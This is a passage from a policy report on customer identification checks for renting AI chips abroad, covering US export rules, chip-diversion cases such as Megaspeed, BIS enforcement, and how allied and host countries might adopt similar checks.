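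Suppose a developer headquartered in Singapore wants to rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, far more than the November 2026 threshold. Its Singaporean founder owns 40 percent of it, and a technology company headquartered in Shanghai owns the other 60 percent. The Shanghai company's largest individual shareholder has a 20 percent stake in that company, which gives the shareholder an indirect share of the developer:

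**60% × 20% = 12%**

That is less than half of what the 25 percent test requires. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have recorded the founder and might have recorded nobody from China. The provider should also have named anyone at the Shanghai company with substantial control of the developer, but a list of shareholders wouldn't show who that was. Under the November rule, the transaction needs a licence because the ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shanghai, and that is the only fact the provider needs.

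Other ownership structures give different results:

| Owners of the Singaporean developer | People to identify under the 2024 proposal | Licence under § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder 40%, Shanghai company 60% | The founder, and anyone at the Shanghai company with substantial control | Yes |
| One investor living in Beijing, 100% | The investor | Probably not, because no parent company has its headquarters in China |
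| Founder 20%, five unrelated Chinese funds 16% each | Only people with substantial control, such as the founder | Probably not, because no single fund controls the developer |

In the last two cases, the due diligence that BIS now expects should still reveal the Chinese owners and give the provider a reason to ask who really runs the developer.

BIS used a third test, based on ownership, in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025. The rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company that they own at least half of. BIS then paused it (Miller Chevalier, 2026).

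Moving a company's headquarters can also change the result of the headquarters test, even if the engineers and shareholders stay the same. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

Both tests fail if someone secretly holds shares for another person and the provider relies on a company register, because registers mostly contain what companies declare about themselves.

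### Chinese developers on chips in third countries

In several documented cases, a Chinese developer had little reason to hide. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their company had rented about 300 servers there, which would hold about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. It rented them first through a Singaporean subsidiary and later through a company registered in Malaysia with local directors.

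A provider that read only the Malaysian company's list of directors would have seen local names. If it had traced the owners, it should have found the Chinese company. But US export controls did not generally forbid such a rental at the time, so the provider could have identified its customer correctly and still rented it the servers.

That November, the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, a developer in Shanghai, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the chips and knew who its customer was, so an identity check would have revealed nothing new. The 2024 proposal would not have required Indosat to report the rental to the US government. Each Blackwell chip has at least twice the TPP of an H100, which puts the cluster at no less than six times the November 2026 threshold. Indosat would need a licence to begin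 such a rental today.

Smuggling is a different problem, because the buyer wants the chips themselves. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. One defendant was a co-founder and board member of Supermicro. The charges concern hardware sales, so a cloud provider's checks on its customers would not have exposed the alleged scheme. The seller's checks on its buyers might have, but prosecutors allege that people inside the company were helping to defeat them.

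### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singaporean cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. US investigators suspect that it diverted chips to China. The case shows the uses and limits of tracing ownership through public records.

*Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) traces Megaspeed's ownership through Singapore's business register. Megaspeed, which Bloomberg has described as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, was called 7Road International until March 2023. That month its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, which bore the Chinese name of its managing director, Alice Huang. In November 2023, Swiftdata, a newly formed Singaporean company, acquired all the shares. Swiftdata and Megaspeed have the same sole director, Tan Yong Pong.

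Someone checking Megaspeed would therefore find a Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent, Swiftdata, which they would then have to check too. Liang went to Swiftdata's registered address and found an interior design firm that had been there for more than four years and whose co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, since the two firms have the same company secretary and small companies often register an address where they don't work. But it would have given a supplier good reason to ask more questions before a large sale.

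Megaspeed's assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and Bloomberg found that its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. If each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the server, that would be about 115,000 chips, several times the number needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Megaspeed's auditors gave its accounts the most favourable opinion available.

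The US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) issued a joint statement on Megaspeed on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation of the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Agents from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security and Singaporean police then visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation.

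In February 2025, Singapore began its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Police wanted to know whether the servers then went elsewhere.

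The ministry describes Alice Huang as "one of the key controllers" of Megaspeed. Police found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. For this, they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore. Liang reports that she was a director from March to November 2023, so a provider that copied directors' names from the register in 2025 would probably have missed her. A provider that asked who ran the company should have found her, but only if it got an honest answer.

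No one has publicly proved the allegation that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and no criminal charges against it were known as of early December 2026. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. In the rule, Commerce cited a "significant risk" that these companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that diversion took place.

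One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) found records of a June 2024 agreement in which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment to Apex as security. The agreement was still active in November 2026. Culper Research, an investment firm, has alleged that Alibaba may have used Apex to finance billions of dollars of Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to gain if investors believed the allegation, because it had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

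Megaspeed told reporters that its business was "legitimate and lawful" and that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). It has hired an American law firm to review its compliance with export controls and count its chips (Cheong, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still looking into whether the company broke Singaporean law (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

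Speedmatrix reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025 (Chuah (2026), *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*). Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix imports its own servers for data centres it rents. The ministry has inspected those sites but denies having cleared the company (Tan (2026), *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

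The customer identification rules proposed in 2024 would not have applied to Megaspeed's purchases, because Megaspeed was buying hardware, not renting it from an American cloud company. If the chips went to China, investigators would have needed to count the chips at the data centres or trace the shipments to find out. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese developers rented them, Megaspeed could have identified those developers correctly and still rented to them, because the United States had no general ban on such rentals.

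An ownership check by the supplier could have mattered more. From November 2023, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed a licence if it had an ultimate parent headquartered in China. A loan secured on equipment does not make the lender a parent or a beneficial owner, so neither ownership test would have identified Apex. A provider could notice such a loan by asking where a customer's money comes from, but the payment details required by the 2024 proposal would not necessarily have shown who had financed the customer.

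### How well identity checks work in banking

No reliable figure exists for how often a shell company gets a bank account under false pretences. The best-known experiment tested an earlier step, setting up the company. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that create companies for clients, spread across 182 countries. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for the identification that international standards require, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all.

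The experiment suggests that a determined customer can get a company with no reliable record of its owner before approaching a bank or a cloud provider. The provider then has to find out who the owner is, which the firm that created the company never asked. However, the experiment only obtained email offers to set up companies, and a bank might still have turned those companies away.

A review of British banks is closer to the situation of a cloud provider with a few very large customers. In 2011, the Financial Services Authority, Britain's financial regulator at the time, published the results of visits to 27 banking groups that handled high-risk customers. More than half had failed to make meaningful extra checks in high-risk situations. About a third had dismissed serious allegations about customers without properly investigating them, and some seemed unwilling to give up very profitable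 customers. The regulator chose banks with a lot of international business, so the results do not describe banks in general.

A cloud provider with only a few very large customers can afford to check them thoroughly. It could spend $50,000, less than 0.04 percent of the price of a $140 million training run, to visit a customer's offices, interview its managers, trace the loans that pay for the chips, and ask for evidence of earlier work. A reporter found in a single visit that Swiftdata did not appear to use its registered address.

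A customer who spends that much is also harder to turn away, as the British review suggests. A salesperson who doubts the customer's story still has a strong reason to accept a $140 million contract. Unlike most small fraudsters, large customers can also pay for professional advice on their corporate structure and present a real business with staff and audited accounts.

The banking evidence therefore suggests that honest and careless customers will give their true names, and that a provider that investigates seriously will identify many of the dishonest ones. It gives little reason to expect that a provider will identify them if it only collects documents or would rather not know who they are.

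### How BIS enforces the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to cover exports of every kind with a small staff, roughly 600 people in recent years. Congress raised its budget from $191 million in fiscal year 2025 to $235 million in 2026, and BIS's annual report describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026. Miller Chevalier reports significant staff turnover since the start of 2025 and slower licensing. BIS's own figures show little change in processing times through the end of 2025. It processed about 30,500 license applications that year in an average of 62 days, compared with 60 in 2024. The November 2026 rule will add applications for five more countries.

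In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. These are visits to see whether a buyer is suitable or whether goods are where they should be. Only 54 took place before the goods were shipped. Officers posted to American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks. There have been about a dozen such officers in recent years, so each averaged about 135 checks, on goods ranging from aircraft parts to chips.

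An officer who visits a data centre can count the servers and compare serial numbers. But to find out who uses the chips remotely, the officer needs the operator's account records and some way to confirm that the names in them are real. The operator may not have to cooperate. Singapore's home affairs ministry, for example, describes the BIS visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 as voluntary.

Investigators also depend on records in other countries. Singaporean police wanted information from Supermicro about the servers they were tracing, and the ministry complains that the company gave limited cooperation. Singapore first asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and had received little by November 2026. Both governments were investigating Megaspeed during that time.

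BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Much of the increase came from very few cases. Cadence Design Systems, which sold chip-design software and hardware to listed organisations in China, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Without Cadence, civil penalties would have been about $13 million, not much more than the $10 million of the year before.

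Penalties can be large compared with the business involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million in February 2026, the most the law allowed in that case. The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36.2 million for selling $72.4 million of sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence, according to BIS. Bosch paid half the value of the sales even though it reported itself and cooperated.

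The Cadence case is the most relevant to identity checks. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold to a military university on the Entity List that was buying under another name, and some of those employees knew the customer's real identity. Asking for more documents would not have helped, because the company already had the information. Large fines give managers a reason to act on what their sales staff know.

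Fines work best against companies like these, which have assets in the United States or depend on doing business there. A cloud company abroad that deceives its suppliers may have neither, so BIS relies mainly on cutting off its supply of chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, at least five months after Commerce opened its investigation. Commerce took another 17 months to add the company to the Entity List. A customer with a false identity could finish several frontier training runs in that time.

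## Extending customer checks to allied and host countries

Several proposals would have other governments impose customer checks themselves. A data centre operator in Johor, for example, may be free to refuse to show a visiting BIS officer its customer accounts, but Malaysia could pass a law requiring the operator to disclose them. Such a law could cover every cloud company in the country, including local ones like YTL and subsidiaries of American companies, so there would be no need to decide which ones count as US providers.

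A US duty that covered foreign subsidiaries could reach at most about 81 percent of the world's AI computing power. Matching duties in every other country except China could raise that to about 90 percent. The difference is about 4 million H100s, while a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs only 32,000.

### Four mechanisms

The simplest idea is for allies to pass matching laws. In October 2023, Egan and Heim listed international alignment as one of four tasks for the US government, alongside building its own scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter version, in which national governments or an international body would make large providers verify every customer above a threshold and refuse further computing power to any who had not been verified. Regulators would inspect the providers' identity records, usage logs and system configurations.

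Allies would need to change the 2024 proposal before adopting it, because it covered only foreign customers. If France copied it unchanged, French providers would report a developer from Jakarta but not one from Paris. The Parisian developer could then train a model on a French cloud without the provider reporting it to any government, although an American provider would have had to report the same run in Virginia.

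The United States could instead attach customer checks to the chips, through export licences or agreements with host governments. BIS did this in January 2026 for H200-class chips going to China. A month earlier, IFP proposed that export packages under the American AI Exports Program include baseline security measures, such as customer verification, if they give a foreign country direct access to a lot of computing power. In return, the programme offers federal financing, faster export licensing and diplomatic support.

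The financing alone may not persuade many hosts. According to IFP, the two US agencies likely to provide it have about $305 billion for the next six years, which must also pay for energy, transport and other projects. The large American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. Faster access to chips is probably worth more to a host. Agreements also take time to negotiate. IFP notes that American officials spent a year in intensive talks with the Emirates and could not do the same in dozens of markets at once.

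Under a certification scheme, an independent auditor would check providers against a common standard, and governments would let only certified providers receive large numbers of chips. The January 2026 rule already requires an independent laboratory to confirm the specifications of every shipment of chips to China. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time. But the rule doesn't require anyone independent to examine the Chinese buyer's customer checks, which the exporter only describes to BIS. Auditing those checks would be harder than testing chips because a customer's owners, unlike a chip's specifications, can change the day after an audit.

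*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. A new international organisation would judge whether each country oversees AI to an agreed standard. Certified countries could then refuse to export chips to uncertified countries, or to import goods made with AI there. Applying this to customer checks would give host countries a strong reason to supervise their cloud providers, but it would also penalise careful providers for the failures of others in the same country.

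A shared register of large customers would help most with developers who split their training runs between countries, because national regulators could add the rentals together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related register that would track the sale and transfer of AI chips. That register would show how much computing capacity a country has, but not who rents it. A customer register would be more sensitive, because a spy who got into it would learn who was training large models and where.

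### The Financial Action Task Force

Banking is the usual model for extending such checks across borders. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Egan and Heim cite its recommendations and its list of high-risk countries. *Governing Through the Cloud* borrows "enhanced due diligence", in which a bank investigates a risky customer more closely and may commission an intelligence report on the customer's owners.

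The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has 40 recommendations, under which countries should make banks identify customers and their beneficial owners, keep the records for at least five years, and report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit. FATF cannot pass laws, and each country adapts these measures to its own legal and financial system.

Countries then review each other. A team of foreign experts reads each country's laws and visits its officials and banks. The team separately rates whether the country has the right rules and whether those rules work in practice. The other member countries discuss the report before FATF publishes it.

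A country that does badly in a FATF evaluation usually gets a year to improve before FATF considers putting it on a public list. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to correct serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. For countries on the "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea, FATF asks other governments to require extra checks and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. It updates both lists three times a year.

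FATF cannot fine a country, but grey-listing one makes foreign banks and investors warier of it. In the IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The United Arab Emirates spent two years on the grey list and left it in February 2024 after completing an agreed plan.

FATF has changed laws more than practice. In a 2022 review, it found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 percent in 2012. But only 9 percent were effective at preventing people from misusing companies, for example to hide who owns them. Cloud providers would face the same problem with shell companies.

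FATF has also been slow to extend its rules to a new industry. In 2019 it decided that cryptocurrency exchanges should pass on the names of the people sending and receiving money. Six years later, 99 of the more than 200 jurisdictions committed to FATF's standards had passed the necessary laws or were working on them. At that pace, several generations of AI models would come out before a cloud standard took effect.

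Peer review might work better for cloud providers than for banks, because a country may have hundreds of banks but only a few cloud providers large enough for frontier training. Reviewers could examine each of these providers, including its files on its largest customers. They could also compare the computing capacity recorded in those files with the number of chips delivered to the country, a check that bank reviewers lack.

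FATF's lists depend on thousands of banks treating listed countries with suspicion. The United States could enforce a similar list for customer checks by using its own export licences to restrict a listed country's main supply of AI chips. This pressure would be stronger, but one government would control it, and host countries might see the standard as American policy.

Governments would also find it harder to agree on a purpose for these checks than for anti-money-laundering rules. Hardly any government defends money laundering, and China belongs to FATF, but training a large model is usually legal and many governments subsidise it. China would have little reason to join a scheme whose other members used it to deny Chinese developers access to their chips.

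### What the Emirates have agreed to

The clearest published commitment by a host country is in the US-UAE partnership of May 2025. The two governments agreed to "enhance Know-Your-Customer protocols" for a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). They reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. They did not explain in the announcement what providers would have to ask customers, or whether anyone would report training runs.

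G42, which is building the campus, is testing a system called the "Common Operating Picture." According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and shows American partners in real time whether prohibited users have access. If it works as described, it would give them newer information than they would get from the reports in the 2024 proposal.

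However, the embassy has an interest in presenting the system favourably, and an American official quoted on the same page calls it voluntary. The system's stated purpose is to keep out users who would break US or Emirati law. An Emirati developer training a frontier model would be an authorised user, and the embassy does not claim that G42 would report the size of the training run.

The United States has also given the Emirates easier access to chips. In November 2025, Commerce authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026). That many chips would provide at least as much computing power as 70,000 H100s, more than twice the number needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Commerce attached security and reporting requirements to the approvals but did not publish their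 detailed terms.

On 10 July 2026, the United States loosened its export controls on the Emirates more generally (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). It moved the country to Group A:5, which BIS uses for close partners. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) considered it unclear what the United States had received in return.

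The change may have removed one way for BIS to require customer checks. Before the AI Diffusion Rule, the licence requirement that BIS restored in November 2026 did not apply to Group A:5 countries, even those that also belonged to a restricted group. If BIS also restored that exemption, advanced chips can now go to the Emirates without a destination licence, so BIS has no such licence to attach conditions to. A government needs to get a trusted host's reporting commitments before rewarding that host with licence-free chips.

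### Duties in other countries

Malaysia's existing controls mainly concern the movement of chips. In July 2025, the country began requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export American AI chips or ship them through its territory, according to the trade ministry (MITI) statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the ministry relied on a clause meant for goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A cloud company in Johor that rents its chips to a developer in Shanghai doesn't need this permit because it isn't exporting them.

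Malaysia went further in November 2026, but only for seven companies. Its investment authority planned to advise all data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve Megaspeed and the six other companies that Washington had just put on the Entity List, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Operators can follow this advice by checking names against a list, but that would not reveal a newly formed company with the same owners. The authority already keeps records of data centre operators and tenants, which it used to establish that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary was neither in Malaysia. Malaysia could build a register of large cloud customers from these records, though a tenant may rent out its own chips to customers the authority doesn't know.

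The timing suggests that American pressure had some effect. On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its threats against countries that tolerate evasion. Two days later, Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply with the US rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The advice about listed companies followed on 24 November. Malaysia has a lot of investment to protect, having attracted 123.5 billion ringgit for data centres and cloud services in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). But some of those projects depend on Chinese customers, so strict customer checks could also reduce investment.

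Its neighbours Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore have promised less, and none of them appears to have made cloud companies identify large customers. Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised to "more closely scrutinize" companies, especially data centres (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Indonesia was reviewing the US rule and asking companies about its effects. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws.

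Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary during an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found server racks without the expected chips. Such cooperation is useful once investigators suspect a company, but it would not alert them to an unknown developer.

In Europe and East Asia, the duties most similar to customer checks fall on AI developers instead of their cloud providers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act requires developers to give notice at 10²⁵ operations, but only if they intend to sell in Europe. Neither law requires cloud companies to report a customer's training run. Britain and Japan do not appear to have such a requirement either.

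The United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands have joined Pax Silica, the State Department's programme on economic security in the AI supply chain. The members could agree on a common customer check, though the embassy's description of the programme does not mention one. Singapore was still subject to the new licence requirement in November despite its membership.

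### Who would receive the reports

Providers could report directly to the US Commerce Department, which would be fast, but host countries would probably resist. Lawfare warned at the time that even the 2024 proposal, which left out foreign subsidiaries, could worry allies.

The United States faced this problem before with bank accounts. A 2010 law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, pressed foreign banks to report their American customers by threatening to withhold 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. Many banks could not comply without breaking their own countries' privacy laws, so the US Treasury negotiated agreements with foreign governments. Under the most common type of agreement, banks report to their own country's tax authority, which passes the information to the United States.

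A similar agreement could let a German cloud company report to a German regulator and provide the international legal basis that the GDPR requires when a foreign authority demands personal data. Reporting would have to be much faster than the exchange of bank data between tax authorities, which happens only once a year. If the provider and the regulator each had 15 days, Commerce would receive the report after 30 days, halfway through a 60-day training run.

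An international secretariat might seem more neutral and could combine reports from several countries, but someone would still have to decide which governments may read them. FATF avoids that decision by leaving suspicious-transaction reports with national units, which exchange them case by case. That works when investigators in one country already know what to ask, but the United States would not learn about a training run that it did not suspect.

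### Reports on a host's own developers

A reporting scheme would require much more of host countries than the tax agreements do. Under those agreements, foreign governments give the United States information about Americans. The wider system that many other countries use works the same way: each government learns about its own residents' accounts abroad. If countries exchanged training reports on that principle, France would tell Indonesia about the developer from Jakarta, and the United States would receive reports only on American developers.

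The United States wants information about all foreign developers, including those in allied countries. France might agree to pass on a report about an Indonesian developer, since this would affect few French businesses. It has much less reason to reveal when the French company Mistral starts a large training run, how many chips it uses and when it expects to finish. A French minister could reasonably fear that American officials would share that information with Mistral's competitors.

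France could also ask for equivalent reports on OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has few such reports to share, since Trump revoked the order that required American developers to report their training plans. A future exchange of reports would probably require a new American reporting duty that covers domestic customers as well as foreign ones.

As a compromise, each host country might keep the full reports on its own developers and share only the number of large runs and their approximate size. For example, the US government would know that someone in France was training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but not who. It could ask the French government about safety precautions, which may be enough if the two governments trust each other. This arrangement would be of little use if the host government owned the developer and wanted to hide the project.

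If a host government is reluctant to share customer names, BIS can still demand them from a company as a condition of its licence to buy chips. This only partly solves the problem, because a developer that buys its own chips, as Mistral planned to do near Paris, has no cloud customers to name. BIS would have to require the developer to report on itself, but it generally couldn't do this through a licence in closely allied countries, where buyers generally don't need one.

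### One large host outside the scheme

Suppose every country outside China joined except one host with 2 percent of the world's AI computing power. With about 44 million H100s in the world, that host would have 880,000, enough for 27 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations. A developer who wants to avoid a report needs only one site with 32,000 chips, less than a tenth of a percent of the world total.

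A host country could profit from not adopting the checks, because developers who dislike disclosure would move their training there and local cloud companies could charge them more. Banking has the same problem with secrecy havens, but a bank in a haven still needs foreign banks to move dollars, whereas a cloud customer only needs to copy the finished parameters over the internet.

Control over the supply of chips is the best answer to this problem because the host needs new chips to keep up. At recent growth rates, a year's sales make up about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold. A host that received no new chips for a year would fall from 2 percent of that total to about 0.8 percent. But it would keep its 880,000 H100s and could still train 27 models at the threshold. Cutting off supply makes a host less attractive for the next frontier model but does not stop it from serving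 developers who are somewhat behind.

The threat to refuse chips also has to be believable, but a large host could reasonably expect an exception. Refusing it chips would cost American companies sales and might offend a government whose help Washington wants on other matters. Freifeld linked the relaxation for the Emirates to their growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

### Evidence that an extension works

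The most convincing sign that a host country is committed to the checks would be a report on its own leading developer, delivered before the training run ended. Reports on Chinese companies would be weaker evidence, because hosts already risk American penalties for ignoring those customers.

Governments could also test providers directly. Officials from one member country could try to rent 40,000 chips in another through a shell company, with only a few people in the host government informed. If most providers identified the real customer, the checks would be working better than the equivalent checks on company formation. These tests would reveal more than a review of written procedures, since FATF has found good rules much more often than good practice.

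Reviewers could also compare the number of chips a country has received with the number reported. Suppose a country had received 500,000 H100s, and its providers' reports and its developers' own declarations accounted for 450,000. The missing 50,000 would be enough for a reportable run. A gap below 32,000 would rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at the usual efficiency, but not smaller or slower runs.

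The standard would be hardest to enforce against an important ally that failed its review. Smaller host countries would have reason to take the standard seriously if the other members published the result and withheld chips until the ally corrected its checks. If the ally kept its supply, smaller hosts could expect to keep theirs after failing a review too.
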